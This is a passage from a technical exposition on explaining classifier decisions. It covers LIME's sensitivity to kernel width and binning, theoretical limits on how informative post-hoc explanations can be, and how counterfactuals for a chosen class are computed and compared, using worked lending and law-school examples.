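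| −2 to 2 | −0.6 | 0.25 | −1.67 | 0.37 |
| −3 to 3 | 2.4 | 0.51 | 0.42 | −1.18 |
| −5 to 5 | 12 | 0.77 | 0.08 | −0.25 |

The nearest input with a score of 1 is x = −0.35. The line fitted to the narrowest neighbourhood reaches a score of 1 just past that point, while the line for h = 3 reaches it at x = 0.42, where the actual score has fallen to −1.18. Each line is the best straight approximation for its neighbourhood. The score rises overall across a wide interval but falls near the input.

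Checking fidelity at only one width can miss a slope with the wrong sign. In the widest neighbourhood, the surrogate has an R² of 0.77, higher than linear LIME achieved on any of the five classification tasks, but its slope has the wrong sign for small changes. Comparing widths reveals the problem, because the slope changes sign and R² drops to zero before rising again. It is therefore sensible to fit the surrogate at several widths and report only the signs and rankings that hold across the range of changes the reader cares about. If they don't hold, either the explanation needs to state its width or a linear explanation is unsuitable for this input.

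Wachter and colleagues make the same argument in an appendix, also with a curve in one variable. They fitted lines to the curve around the same point over different ranges, and some sloped upwards while others sloped downwards. They compare the problem to telling a driver which way is north. That is enough for a short trip, but on a longer one the road may double back, and a driver going a very long way may do best to ignore the compass and join a main road.

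They then imagined a person who wants a score of −10 or lower. The line that described the curve exactly at the starting point predicted a score of −10 at x = −2.5, where the true score was 91.5. Two other lines were flat and implied that only a score of 0 was possible. A fourth put the answer near x = 0.9, close to a local maximum. An input of x = 2.15 would have given the desired score, but none of the lines helped to find it, including the one accurate near the starting point.

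The cubic behaves the same way if the threshold is 3 instead of 1. The narrowest line then leads to x = −1.25 and the line for h = 3 leads to x = 1.25, but the true scores at those points are 1.80 and −1.80. The score first reaches 3 at x = 2.10. Choosing the width well helps only when the desired outcome lies within the region that one straight line fits well.

On real data, kernel width affects LIME's error, but a narrower kernel is not always better. When Shrestha and colleagues explained a neural network trained on wine data, LIME's RMSE rose from 0.064 at a width of 0.1 to 0.262 at 1 and 0.811 at 4. For a simple probabilistic classifier trained on liver-patient data, the RMSE fell from 0.449 at a width of 0.3 to 0.023 at 4, probably because that classifier gives nearly the same probability to most points in a large region. They also note that LIME's default width is above 1 for any data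 set with at least two features, and so is hardly local.

### How binning changes LIME's coefficients

The arch example left out another setting that affects the coefficients. By default, LIME's software for tables divides each feature into four bins with equal numbers of training points. The surrogate uses only whether a copy falls in the same bin as the input, not the feature's value.

Garreau and von Luxburg worked out what this does when the score is linear and the features are independent and normally distributed. Their formula is equivalent to

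coefficient = a × (average inside the input's bin − average outside it)

where a is the feature's weight in the classifier and the averages are those of the feature's value over the weighted copies. A feature that the classifier ignores has a = 0, so its coefficient is zero apart from sampling noise. This is reassuring, because it means that LIME does not invent influences for a linear score.

The second factor is less reassuring because it depends on where the input lies within the data. Garreau and von Luxburg tested LIME on the function 10·x1 − 10·x2, with eight further features that had no effect. The coefficients of those eight were correctly close to zero, but those of x1 and x2 were about 11.4 and −4.1, although their weights in the function differ only in sign. The researchers advise against relying much on the sizes of the coefficients.

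The second factor can also be zero. Suppose a feature has an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 1, and the input's value is 0.5. The input's bin runs from 0 to 0.674. With a bandwidth of 1, the coefficient is 0.13. Reducing the bandwidth puts more of the weight on copies near 0.5, which is in the upper half of the bin, so the average outside the bin rises relative to the average inside. At a bandwidth of 0.69 the two averages are equal and the coefficient is zero, and at 0.5 the coefficient is −0.11. In the test with ten features, changing the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53 removed x2 from the explanation of the same classifier, while x1 kept a nonzero coefficient.

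This analysis weights the copies by the distance between their actual values and the input's. The default software weights them by how many of their bins match the input's. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, a second 2020 paper by Garreau and von Luxburg, analyses the default version and finds that its explanations of linear functions are also proportional to the function's coefficients and ignore unused features. For functions that are constant within regions of the input space, such as decision trees and random forests, it finds artefacts that can mislead.

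With the default weighting, the bandwidth cannot reduce the coefficient of a linear function to zero, since every copy outside the feature's bin counts equally for that feature. But the coefficient still depends on which quarter of the data the input falls in. For a normally distributed feature with a weight of 1, the coefficient is 1.69 in the top quarter, 0.43 in the second, −0.43 in the third and −1.69 in the bottom. If an applicant were in the top quarter for income and the second for credit history, income's coefficient would be almost four times as large, even if a linear model gave both features the same weight.

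Binning also limits fidelity. The surrogate doesn't use the input's position within its bin, so its output at the input is generally wrong, even when the function being explained is linear. In 100 repetitions, Garreau and von Luxburg found that the errors clustered around a nonzero value, so more samples would not remove them.

### Moving along the direction

The most direct check for an explanation of a decision is to follow it. If the surrogate approximates a score and its coefficients are w, the predicted distance to the boundary along w is

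t = (threshold − surrogate's value at the input) / length of w

To test a linear surrogate, one moves the input slightly past the point where the surrogate predicts a class change and queries the classifier. The surrogate fails the test if the class stays the same, or if it changes much earlier or later than predicted. The test requires coefficients for the features themselves, because a surrogate that uses LIME's bins gives no slope along which to move the input.

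In the arch example, the score at (0.5, 0) is −0.75 and the gradient is (1, 1), so the predicted distance to the boundary is 0.75/1.414, or 0.530. At that distance along the gradient, the score is 0.14, so the class has changed. The actual crossing is at 0.457, so the prediction is 16% too long, and the linear explanation holds reasonably well here.

Querying only the final point can miss a crossing. In the cubic example with a threshold of 1, the line for h = 2 leads to x = −1.67, where the score is too low, but the path there passes through scores above 1 between −0.35 and −1.53. Someone would have to query several points along the path to discover that the direction was right but the step was too long.

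With more than two classes, the check should also record which class the input enters. In the lending example, the direction away from Reject leads into Refer after 0.53 units and never reaches Approve, so the explanation passes the check for how to avoid rejection but fails it for how to get approved. The direction from a surrogate for the margin between Approve and Reject leads to (1, 0), and the model approves the application just beyond that point.

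Other features can matter even when the linear explanation succeeds along one direction. In the earlier example of a network with one ReLU unit, the gradient at the input correctly predicts a crossing at distance 1, but moving along it misses the closer piece of boundary, where x2 has the larger weight. Finding that piece requires searching in other directions or over a wider neighbourhood.

### What follows from an explanation alone

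All these checks need access to the classifier, so an applicant who receives only a decision and an explanation cannot perform them. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what such a person can conclude. Their answer depends on what the person already knows about the classifier. They represent this knowledge as a set of functions that the classifier could be.

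The decision narrows this set to the functions that give the same output at the input. The explanation narrows it further, to those that would also receive the same explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if the second set is less complex than the first. They measure complexity by how well the functions in a set can match random labels:

R(F) = average over random points and signs of [ max over g in F of (1/n)·Σ s_i·g(x_i) ]

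Here x_1 to x_n are random points, each s_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and F is the set of functions. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, since the set may approach the best value without reaching it.) The complexity is 1 if the outputs lie between −1 and 1 and every choice of signs is matched by some function in the set. It is 0 if the set contains only one function, because the random signs cancel out on average.

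If the person knows that the classifier's score is linear, the score and gradient at one point determine the whole function, so the complexity falls to zero and the gradient is as informative as possible. If the person knows only that the score is differentiable and lies between −1 and 1, the gradient is uninformative. We can take a function that matches the random signs at all n points and reshape it in a tiny region around the input to give it any permitted gradient there, without changing its value at any of the n points. The complexity is therefore 1 both before and after the explanation. The gradient rules out functions with a different gradient at the input, but it doesn't limit what the classifier does elsewhere.

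Even when a score is almost linear, its slope at a single point can be misleading. The function x + 0.01·sin(1000x) is never more than 0.01 from the straight line x, yet its slope is 11 at x = 0 and −9 at x = 0.00314. A least-squares line over the interval from −1 to 1 has a slope very close to 1, so here only the wide neighbourhood gives a useful answer, whereas for the cubic with a threshold of 1 only the narrow one does.

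Counterfactuals have a similar weakness. Most algorithms return a nearby input in another class without proving that it is the nearest. Günther and colleagues call this a weak counterfactual and show that it, too, is uninformative over the set of all differentiable functions, because functions that can be fitted to any n labels can also be fitted to one more. A strong counterfactual guarantees that no closer input changes the class. It is informative even over all differentiable functions, because every input within that distance must get the original decision.

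### Adding a statement about smoothness

The gradient at a point is informative about the region around it if the person also knows limits on the gradient's size and on how fast it can change. Günther and colleagues note that limiting the size alone is not enough. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the linear approximation at distance t is wrong by at most β·t²/2.

In the arch example, β is 2, so the error is at most t². The score starts at −0.75 and the gradient has length 1.414, so at distance t the score can be at most

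−0.75 + 1.414·t + t²

This upper bound on the score stays below zero until t reaches 0.411. The score, the gradient and β are therefore enough to guarantee that no change smaller than 0.411 alters the decision. The guarantee is quite tight, since the true distance to the boundary is 0.442. However, they don't prove that following the gradient will ever change the decision, because the lowest possible score along that path, −0.75 + 1.414·t − t², never gets above −0.25. Querying the classifier at the predicted crossing shows directly whether the decision has changed there.

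The smoothness need only hold near the input. For functions with gradients of limited size, an explanation is also informative if its provider certifies a radius around the input and a maximum rate at which the gradient changes within that radius. A weak counterfactual is informative if it comes with its score and a limit on how fast the score can change. If the score is 0.3 and can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, every input within 0.15 of the counterfactual is in the same class as the counterfactual. Weak counterfactuals are also informative about decision trees of limited depth.

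### How far the result reaches in practice

The negative result sets a very demanding standard for what counts as informative. Günther and colleagues point out that any number of uninformative explanations remain uninformative together. The same argument applies to ordinary test results. Knowing a classifier's decisions on a million cases would not reduce the complexity of the set of all differentiable functions, because however the other cases are labelled, some function in the set matches those labels and all million decisions. Yet few people would say that a million test results reveal nothing about a classifier.

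Their result on anchors shows the same gap. An anchor is a rule, such as "income below £20,000 and no savings", together with the share of cases meeting the rule that get the same decision. For decision trees of unlimited depth, an anchor is informative if that share is 100% but not if it is 99%. Someone who meets the rule would still find it useful to know that 99% of such cases are rejected. The definition concerns what an explanation rules out about the function, and a statement about most cases can be useful without ruling out much.

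Random testing can put a likely upper limit on how often the surrogate disagrees with the classifier. Suppose an engineer draws 300 independent samples from a neighbourhood and the surrogate matches the classifier's decision on all of them. If the true rate of disagreement were 1% or more, this would happen less than 5% of the time. The conclusion requires no assumption about smoothness, but it applies only to samples drawn in the same way, and the surrogate could still fail in a small region.

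Real classifiers are also not arbitrary differentiable functions, but they may not be smooth enough for the positive results to apply. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps where a unit switches on, so no finite β holds across the jump. Wang and colleagues found that robust training makes the gradient change less between the input and the boundary, but this is an average over photographs and may not hold for a particular one. Günther and colleagues cite research showing that image classifiers with low curvature can be accurate, but they acknowledge that their theory does not yet establish how small β must be for an explanation to be useful.

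Comparing explanations of similar inputs is a weak substitute for a certified limit. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos computed the cosine between each input's explanation and those of its two nearest neighbours in the data. For linear LIME, the average cosine ranged from 0.65 to 0.98, depending on the data set. They attribute part of this consistency to the rigidity of the linear surrogate. Two inputs whose wide neighbourhoods largely overlap will get similar coefficients even if the classifier's gradient changes sharply between them.

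The result matters most to someone who has only the explanation. That person cannot distinguish the classifier from another function that has the same gradient at the input but behaves very differently a short distance away. A model's owner can exploit this by choosing or manipulating explanations to mislead. Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are unsuitable for audits and high-risk uses unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is stable. That assurance is useful only if someone can verify it, which again requires access to the classifier.

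## Computing a counterfactual for a chosen class

A single query to the classifier shows whether a counterfactual is in the other class. Finding one close to the original input is harder, because it requires a search and a definition of "close", both of which affect the result. With three or more classes, the search also needs a target class.

### The search as a minimisation

Wachter and colleagues take an input x and a desired output y′, and look for the point x′ that solves

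min over x′, max over λ: λ·[f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

The first term is a penalty for missing the desired output, and the second is the distance from the original input. A larger λ allows more distance in exchange for a smaller miss. Any optimiser that can train the network by adjusting its weights can also run this search, which adjusts the input and keeps the weights fixed. Wachter and colleagues solve for x′, raise λ and repeat until the output is close enough to y′. Because the search can get stuck in a local minimum, they start it from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative counterfactuals.

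In the lending example, take the rejected applicant at (0, 0) and let f be the margin between Approve and Reject, 2·x1 − 2. The desired output is 0, where the two classes tie, and the distance is |x1| + |x2|. Credit history has no effect on this margin, so it stays at 0. Once λ exceeds 1/8, the minimum is at

x1 = 1 − 1/(8λ)

This gives an income of 0.875 when λ is 1 and 0.9875 when λ is 10. The model rejects both, and would reject the result for any larger λ, because the distance term always pulls the answer slightly short of the target. The remedy is to set the target beyond the tie. With a desired margin of 0.1 and λ = 10, the income is 1.0375, which the model approves.

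*Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) avoids the penalty by minimising the distance under the constraint that the classifier gives the desired response. It calls the stability of the penalty version a major concern. If the classifier is linear and the distance is a weighted sum of absolute changes, the constrained problem is a linear programme, which standard software solves exactly.

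### The distance function and the law-school experiment

Wachter and colleagues recommend the distance

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

where MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median distance of its values from their own median. For incomes of 20, 25, 30, 35 and 200 thousand pounds, the median is 30 and the distances from it are 10, 5, 0, 5 and 170, so the MAD is 5. The standard deviation is 69, almost all of it due to one person. Dividing by the MAD makes a change cheap in a feature that varies a lot between people. Adding absolute changes, instead of squares, tends to produce answers that alter only a few features. The formula needs adjusting for yes-or-no features, since the MAD is zero whenever more than half the people share one value.

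To show how much the distance matters, Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), entrance exam score and race. They chose data known to produce models biased against black students. The predictions are scaled so that 0 is the average. For five students, the researchers asked what would have to change for the prediction to be 0. The target here is a value rather than a class, but the method is the same. One of the students was black and had a predicted score of −0.77.

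| Distance | GPA | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Squared changes, unscaled | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| Absolute changes, divided by MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

The unscaled distance treats a one-point change in GPA the same as a one-point change in exam score, although GPA has a much narrower range. The search therefore changed GPA and proposed impossible values, including 8.4 and −1.6 for two other students. Scaling the features shifted almost all of the change to the exam score, and using the absolute distance left GPA unchanged.

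In the data, race is 0 for white and 1 for black, but the first search treated it as an ordinary number and returned values such as 0.9 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues then fixed race at 0 in one run and at 1 in another and kept the closer counterfactual. With all three distances, the counterfactuals for both black students changed their race to white, which is direct evidence that the predictions depend on race. Those for the three white students left race unchanged, but Wachter and colleagues warn that this does not show race was irrelevant to their predictions. For one of these students, the earlier search with the unscaled distance had changed race from 0 to 0.9.

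### Exact answers for a linear boundary

When the boundary is a hyperplane, simple formulas give the nearest counterfactual without a search. Suppose the score is w·x + b and must increase by m to reach the boundary. The nearest counterfactual is then x + d, where d is the smallest step for which w·d = m. Which step is smallest depends on the distance used.

With Euclidean (straight-line) distance, the step runs along w:

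d = m·w / (w·w)

*Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) derives the same formula for a w of length 1. Every feature with a nonzero weight changes, in proportion to that weight.

If distance is measured by absolute changes divided by the MAD, moving one unit along feature k changes that feature by MAD_k and the score by |w_k|·MAD_k. The closest counterfactual changes only the feature with the largest |w_k|·MAD_k, by m/w_k. If two features tie for the largest product, splitting the score change between them in any proportion gives the same distance.

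The Mahalanobis distance takes correlations into account. Its square is dᵀC⁻¹d, where C is the covariance matrix of the features, so a step that follows the usual relationship between features is cheaper than one that goes against it. At the cheapest step, the gradient of this quantity, 2C⁻¹d, is parallel to w. Multiplying by C shows that d is parallel to C·w, and the requirement w·d = m fixes its length:

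d = m·Cw / (wᵀCw)

The vector C·w is the pattern that Haufe and colleagues use to interpret linear models, so this counterfactual leaves a suppressor variable unchanged if that variable is uncorrelated with the score. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021) notes that methods that ignore correlations can give unrealistic counterfactuals, and describes adding a Mahalanobis term to prevent this.

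The second lender from earlier, who approves an application if 3·x1 + x2 − 2 is positive, shows how far the answers can differ. An average applicant at (0, 0) needs 2 more points to reach the boundary. The table also includes a distance used in *DASH* (Pal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) that counts only the largest change to any feature.

| Distance | Change in income | Change in credit history |
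|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Absolute, equal MADs | 0.67 | 0 |
| Absolute, MADs of 0.2 for income and 0.7 for credit history | 0 | 2 |
| Mahalanobis, correlation of 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Largest single change | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All five steps end exactly on the boundary, so a real counterfactual would go slightly further. The third row could arise if a few very high incomes accounted for most of the variation in income. Most people's incomes would then be close together, so the MAD would be small and a change in income would add a lot to the distance. The advice switches from "earn more" to "wait for a much longer credit history" even though the model and the applicant stay the same.

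None of these distances measures how hard a change would be for the applicant. The MAD describes how much people differ from each other, which is a poor guide to how easily one person can change. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) cites a list of hidden assumptions behind counterfactual advice, including the assumption that training data can put different features on a common scale. A lender that knows which changes its applicants find difficult should set the weights accordingly.

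### A target class has to beat every rival

A counterfactual for "any other class" has to make just one other class overtake the current one. A counterfactual for a target class t has a stricter condition to meet, since the logit of t must exceed the logit of every other class. If the logits are linear, this is one linear inequality for each rival j:

(w_j − w_t)·x′ + (b_j − b_t) < 0

*On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019) formulates the problem this way. With a weighted absolute distance, the problem is again a linear programme, and with Euclidean distance it is a convex quadratic programme. Both are easy to solve exactly. To find the nearest point in any other class, one can solve the problem for each other class and keep the closest answer.

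For the rejected applicant at (0, 0), the nearest Refer point is (0, 0.5) and the nearest Approve point is (1, 0), so a search for any other class stops at Refer. (Both points are ties, and the model changes its decision just beyond them.)

A second applicant, at (0, 1), has an average income and a credit history one standard deviation above average. The logits are 2 for Reject, 3 for Refer and 0 for Approve, so the model refers the application to a member of staff. The nearest point in any other class is again (0, 0.5), but this time it lies on the border with Reject, so it would show an applicant who wanted to be approved how to be rejected.

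Suppose instead that this applicant asks "why was I referred rather than approved?". The obvious method, moving straight to the line where the pairwise margin between Approve and Refer is zero (x2 = x1 − 0.5), fails because the model rejects the application at the nearest point on that line. That point is (0.75, 0.25), at a distance of 1.06, where the Approve and Refer logits are both 1.5 but the Reject logit is still 2.

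Approval requires both x1 > 1, to beat Reject, and x1 > x2 + 0.5, to beat Refer. If ties are allowed, the nearest point that satisfies both is the corner (1, 0.5), at a distance of 1.12, where all three classes tie. Comparing only the current class with the target class would have missed one of these conditions, and with more classes there are more conditions to check.

The same condition applies to neural networks, although their logits are not linear. Pal and colleagues combine the inequalities into one number, the largest value of z_j − z_t over all rival classes j, and the input is in class t when it is below zero. If any other class is acceptable, the number is the current class's logit minus the highest of the other logits. Either version gives a search method a single score to reduce.

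A probability of 0.5 is the wrong threshold in this setting. *Looking in the Mirror* (2025), which generates counterfactual images, points out that two tied classes each have a probability below 0.5 when other classes hold some of the total. At (1, 0), Approve and Reject have 0.422 each and Refer has the rest. A search that required a 0.5 probability of Approve and changed only income would continue to an income of 1.157, about 16% further than needed to change the decision.

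### Features that cannot change and points that could not exist

The second applicant's nearest approval, (1, 0.5), requires a shorter credit history than the applicant has. A shorter history favors approval in this model because it lowers the logit for Refer, but applicants can't shorten their credit history. If credit history must not fall, the condition x1 > x2 + 0.5 puts the nearest approval at (1.5, 1), at a distance of 1.5. The constraint raises the required income by half a standard deviation.

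The two points are also equally near answers, each 1.5 away from the applicant as measured by |x1| + |x2 − 1|. Every point on the line between them is the same distance away. If software returns only one answer, the point it returns will depend on something unrelated to the applicant, such as where the search started.

Most current methods let the user freeze features, limit their ranges or allow changes in one direction only. How a method enforces these limits affects whether its answers actually change the class. In *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan*, Sin and Toutounchian (2025) find many boundary points by running DBA's line search between pairs of data points from different classes. They discard the points that break a constraint and choose the remaining one closest to the input. If no boundary point matches the features that must stay fixed, they search a box around the input, typically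 within 20% of each value, for the point closest to the boundary. That point may still be on the original side, so someone has to check its class before calling it a counterfactual.

Limits on individual features do not rule out implausible combinations. Census data include many 20-year-olds and many people with doctorates, but few 20-year-olds with doctorates. Minimizing distance without any limits can produce even less plausible results. *Generally-Occurring Model Change for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) gives the example of a medical counterfactual that changes a patient's height by three metres. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore distinguish the nearest counterfactuals from the nearest ones that also lie where real data occur. The second kind can never be closer, because the search has fewer points to choose from.

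The true data distribution is unknown, so methods use substitutes for it. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) measures how far a point is from nearby examples of the target class, and notes that crossing the closest boundary may lead to a region with few such examples. A plausible counterfactual can still require a change that a person cannot make, such as a 40-year-old becoming 22. *FCx* (2026) therefore reports the share of counterfactuals that reach the target class separately from the share that satisfy logical constraints.

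### Several answers at once

One response to the uncertainty about what a person can do is to offer a choice. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, which searches for k counterfactuals together by minimising

average class penalty + λ1·average distance − λ2·diversity

The diversity term is the determinant of a matrix whose entries are 1/(1 + distance) for each pair of counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals a distance D apart, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + D)². This is 0 if they are identical and 0.75 if they are one unit apart, and it approaches 1 as the distance grows.

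DiCE also replaces the squared penalty. If the desired output is a probability of 1, a squared penalty stays above zero after the decision has changed, so the search moves the counterfactual farther from the original input than necessary. The DiCE penalty falls to zero once the log odds of the desired class reach 1, a probability of 0.73. The distance uses the MAD for continuous features and counts any change to a categorical feature, such as occupation, as 1. After the search, an optional step restores features with small changes to their original values, as long as the predicted class stays the same.

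Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 inputs from each of four datasets, covering income, loans, credit risk and bail. Nearly all of its counterfactuals reached the desired class, however many they requested. When they requested ten on the bail data, the next best method, which ran independent searches from random starting points, returned mostly duplicates or failures. Because DiCE also favours variety, its counterfactuals were farther from the input than those from methods that minimised distance alone.

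The printed examples also show that varied suggestions are not necessarily useful. One input was a 22-year-old single woman with a high-school education, whom the model put in the lower income class. One of the four suggestions changed her to a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. Another changed her to a married 47-year-old woman with a white-collar job. Mothilal and colleagues attribute the marriages to a correlation in the data between marriage and income. They propose removing suggestions that break known causal rules, such as those that add a degree while lowering the person's age. Unusable suggestions can still help an auditor by exposing the model's use of features that should not affect the decision.

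DiCE assumes two classes. In the lending example, it could search for approval if we pooled Refer and Reject, and for the second applicant it could return both (1, 0.5) and (1.5, 1). If we instead pooled Refer and Approve as "not rejected", the search could not distinguish approval from referral, so it would not address the applicant's question.

### How counterfactuals differ from adversarial examples

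The adversarial attacks that ABLE uses to bracket the boundary solve almost the same problem as a counterfactual search. Wachter and colleagues describe the output of DeepFool, an adversarial attack on images, as a counterfactual by a different name. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) likewise describes minimising a class penalty plus a distance as similar to attacking the classifier.

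An adversarial attack needs a change that people will not notice, while a counterfactual explanation needs one that they can understand. Attacks usually measure distance in ways that favour tiny changes to many features, and in a large image the effects of these changes add up. Suppose a linear score gives each of 150,000 pixel values a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every value by 0.01 in the right direction moves the score by 15, although no single change is visible. The altered image is very close to the original by the attack's distance measure, but a viewer could not learn from it why the classifier chose the original class.

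Wachter and colleagues suggest that such images lie slightly outside the space of real images. They say a counterfactual should come from a "possible world" as well as a close one, and conclude that reliable counterfactuals for images need a better description of what real images look like. This is less of a problem for a table with eight features, because a person can quickly read a short list of changes and judge whether it makes sense.

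Pal and colleagues compared the two kinds of method on tabular data with rules about which features could change. Two attacks, DeepFool and FAB, mostly returned points that reached the desired class but broke the rules. A third attack, which follows the gradient and then halves the distance back to the input, returned points that reached the class and satisfied the rules in 93.6% of cases. But only 41.1% of its points were within 5% of the closest one found by any of the fast methods. On gene-expression data, where every feature is continuous, DeepFool and FAB still mostly broke the rules. The gradient attack did much better there. For two of the three distances, its points were always within 5% of the closest, which was a better result than that of Pal and colleagues' own method.

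### Recent methods and their results with several classes

Sanderson, Mao and Woo (2026) argue in *GradCFA* that research on counterfactuals has neglected multiclass problems. Their method adds terms for plausibility and the number of changed features to an objective like DiCE's. It uses cross-entropy for the target class, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of that class's probability. When the search settles on a poor answer, the method adds random noise to the changed features and starts again.

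The method was tested on body-weight data with seven classes and fetal health data with three. Distance is the average change per feature in units of the MAD, and probability is what the classifier assigns to the target class.

| Data | Classes | Average distance | Features changed | Average target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight | 7 | 0.21 | 23% | 0.76 |
| Fetal health | 3 | 0.34 | 35% | 0.79 |

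The last column, which Sanderson and colleagues call validity, is the average probability of the target class, so it does not show what share of answers reached that class. An average of 0.76 could mean that every answer reached it with a probability of 0.76, or that three quarters had a probability of 1 and the rest failed with 0.04. The main distances also make the method look slightly better than it is. They match the results for a single starting class in each data set, and for body weight the distance rose to 0.35 for the class farthest up the scale. Sanderson and colleagues chose the settings by trying values on the test data, which would tend to improve all these figures. They compared the method with its competitors only on a two-class credit problem, where its answers were farther from the input than those of DiCE (0.15 against 0.12) but had a higher target probability (0.78 against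 0.64).

*GradCFA* overstates the gap in earlier work. In 2019, *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* already covered counterfactuals for a chosen class, as did *Efficient computation of counterfactual explanations of LVQ models* for models that assign an input to the class of the most similar prototype. Both papers dealt with models simple enough to allow exact answers. Finding the nearest counterfactual for a ReLU neural network is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

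DASH, the method of Pal and colleagues, drops the guarantee to run faster. It first changes one feature at a time, choosing the step size from an upper limit on how fast each feature can change the score. It then takes steps along the gradient at the most promising points. It also uses the linear formula that holds at such a point to plan a new step from the original input, because that formula may describe the nearby boundary better than the one at the input. It applies the constraints to every candidate, keeps up to 16 for the next round and stops after at most ten rounds. If it has found a counterfactual, it tries to move that point back towards the input while keeping it in the chosen class.

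Across 9,000 cases from four tabular datasets, DASH found an answer within 5% of the best known distance in 94.6% of cases, with a median search time of 0.061 seconds. In the 3,448 cases where an exact solver proved the minimum distance, DASH always reached the desired class, and 82.7% of its answers were within 1% of the minimum. This is strong evidence that DASH works well on two-class problems. Pal and colleagues give the formulas for a target class among several, but their program and experiments cover only classifiers with a single output.

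Other recent work reduces several classes to two before computing counterfactuals. Saleem, Raza and Williams (2026), in *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation*, train a program to change features step by step until the class changes. Their penicillin production data include several types of fault, which they merge into a single "fault" class. The counterfactuals can show how a faulty batch could have been normal, but not why it had one fault rather than another.

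Distances should also be reported with the success rate. *Multi-SpaCE* (2025), which compares methods for time series, calculates distance only for the answers that changed the class. One competing method often had the shortest distances but rarely changed the class, perhaps because it succeeded only on inputs close to the boundary. Pal and colleagues avoid this bias by counting every failure against the method.

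### When the lender retrains the model

The nearest counterfactual is the one most easily invalidated by a change in the model, because it lies beside the boundary. Suppose the lender tells the rejected applicant that an income of 1.01 would be enough for approval. The applicant reaches it a year later, but the lender has since retrained the model, and the constant logit for Reject has risen from 2 to 2.1. The Approve logit at 1.01 is 2.02, so the model rejects the application again. An income of 1.1 would have been enough under both models. The second applicant's point near (1, 0.5) is even more fragile, because a small rise in either the Reject or the Refer logit would invalidate it.

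This can happen even if the lender does not change its policy. Pawelczyk and colleagues point out that several models can be about equally accurate on the same data and still disagree about individuals, so the choice between them is partly arbitrary. They compared nearest counterfactuals with ones that lie where real data occur. Those near real data required larger changes under the original model but were more likely to remain valid under another. This suggests that choosing the nearest counterfactual is a poor rule when the person needs time to act, although it may be the right one for describing the current boundary.

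*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) trains several models and looks for points where they agree. With more than two classes, it averages each class's probability over the models and requires the target class's average to exceed a chosen level. This helps the counterfactual stay valid under differences like those among the trained models, but not if the lender later decides to accept less risk. A higher level gives more protection but usually requires a larger change from the applicant, so the lender has to decide how much extra income to require to make its advice more likely to stay valid.

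## Comparing the direction with the counterfactual on the same decision

For the rejected applicant in the lending example, the direction away from Reject gives credit history 2.7 times the weight of income, but the nearest counterfactual for approval changes only income. Subtracting the original input from the counterfactual makes the two comparable, because it gives one number per feature, as a linear explanation does. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) treat counterfactuals this way in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*. The remaining differences come from the classes compared, the distance function and the shape of the boundary.

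### When the two explanations agree

The two explanations point the same way when the classifier has two classes, its boundary is linear and the counterfactual search uses Euclidean distance. A linear explanation of the score then consists of the weights w, and the shortest step to the boundary is parallel to w. For the second lender, whose score is 3·x1 + x2 − 2, the coefficients are (3, 1) and the average applicant's counterfactual step is (0.6, 0.2), so the ratio is 3 to 1 in both.

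LIME's coefficients and the counterfactual step may have opposite signs. LIME usually explains the probability of the predicted class, so its coefficients point further into that class, while a counterfactual leads out of it. *FIMAP* (Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues) therefore reverses the sign of the counterfactual step before comparing it with LIME's coefficients.

Even when the directions match, the two explanations contain different information. A reader can calculate the counterfactual from the weights and the current score, but can recover only the ratio of the weights from the counterfactual alone, not how steeply the score changes.

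Changing the distance function changes the counterfactual but not the coefficients. With absolute distance, the second lender's nearest counterfactual changes only income or only credit history, depending on the MADs, although both features keep their weights. Computing the direction at another point would not remove this difference, because a flat boundary has the same normal everywhere. Freezing a feature has a similar effect, since it limits the steps the search may take without changing how the score responds.

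When the boundary is curved, the gradient at the input can differ in direction from the step to the counterfactual. In the arch example, the gradient gives the two features equal weight, but the step to the nearest boundary point changes x1 by 1.77 times as much as x2. If the boundary is smooth, its normal at that point is parallel to the step, so the direction and the counterfactual agree if one computes the direction there. But finding that point requires solving the counterfactual problem first, so the linear explanation no longer avoids that computation.

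### The lending results side by side

With three classes, the explanations differ even though the lending model's logits are linear. The table shows where the applicant at (0, 0) would end up by following each explanation.

| Explanation | Boundary point (income, credit history) | Distance | Class beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction away from Reject | (0.184, 0.5) | 0.53 | Refer |
| Nearest counterfactual, any class | (0, 0.5) | 0.50 | Refer |
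| Gradient of P(Approve) | (1, −0.27) | 1.04 | Approve |
| Margin between Approve and Reject | (1, 0) | 1.00 | Approve |
| Nearest counterfactual, Approve | (1, 0) | 1.00 | Approve |

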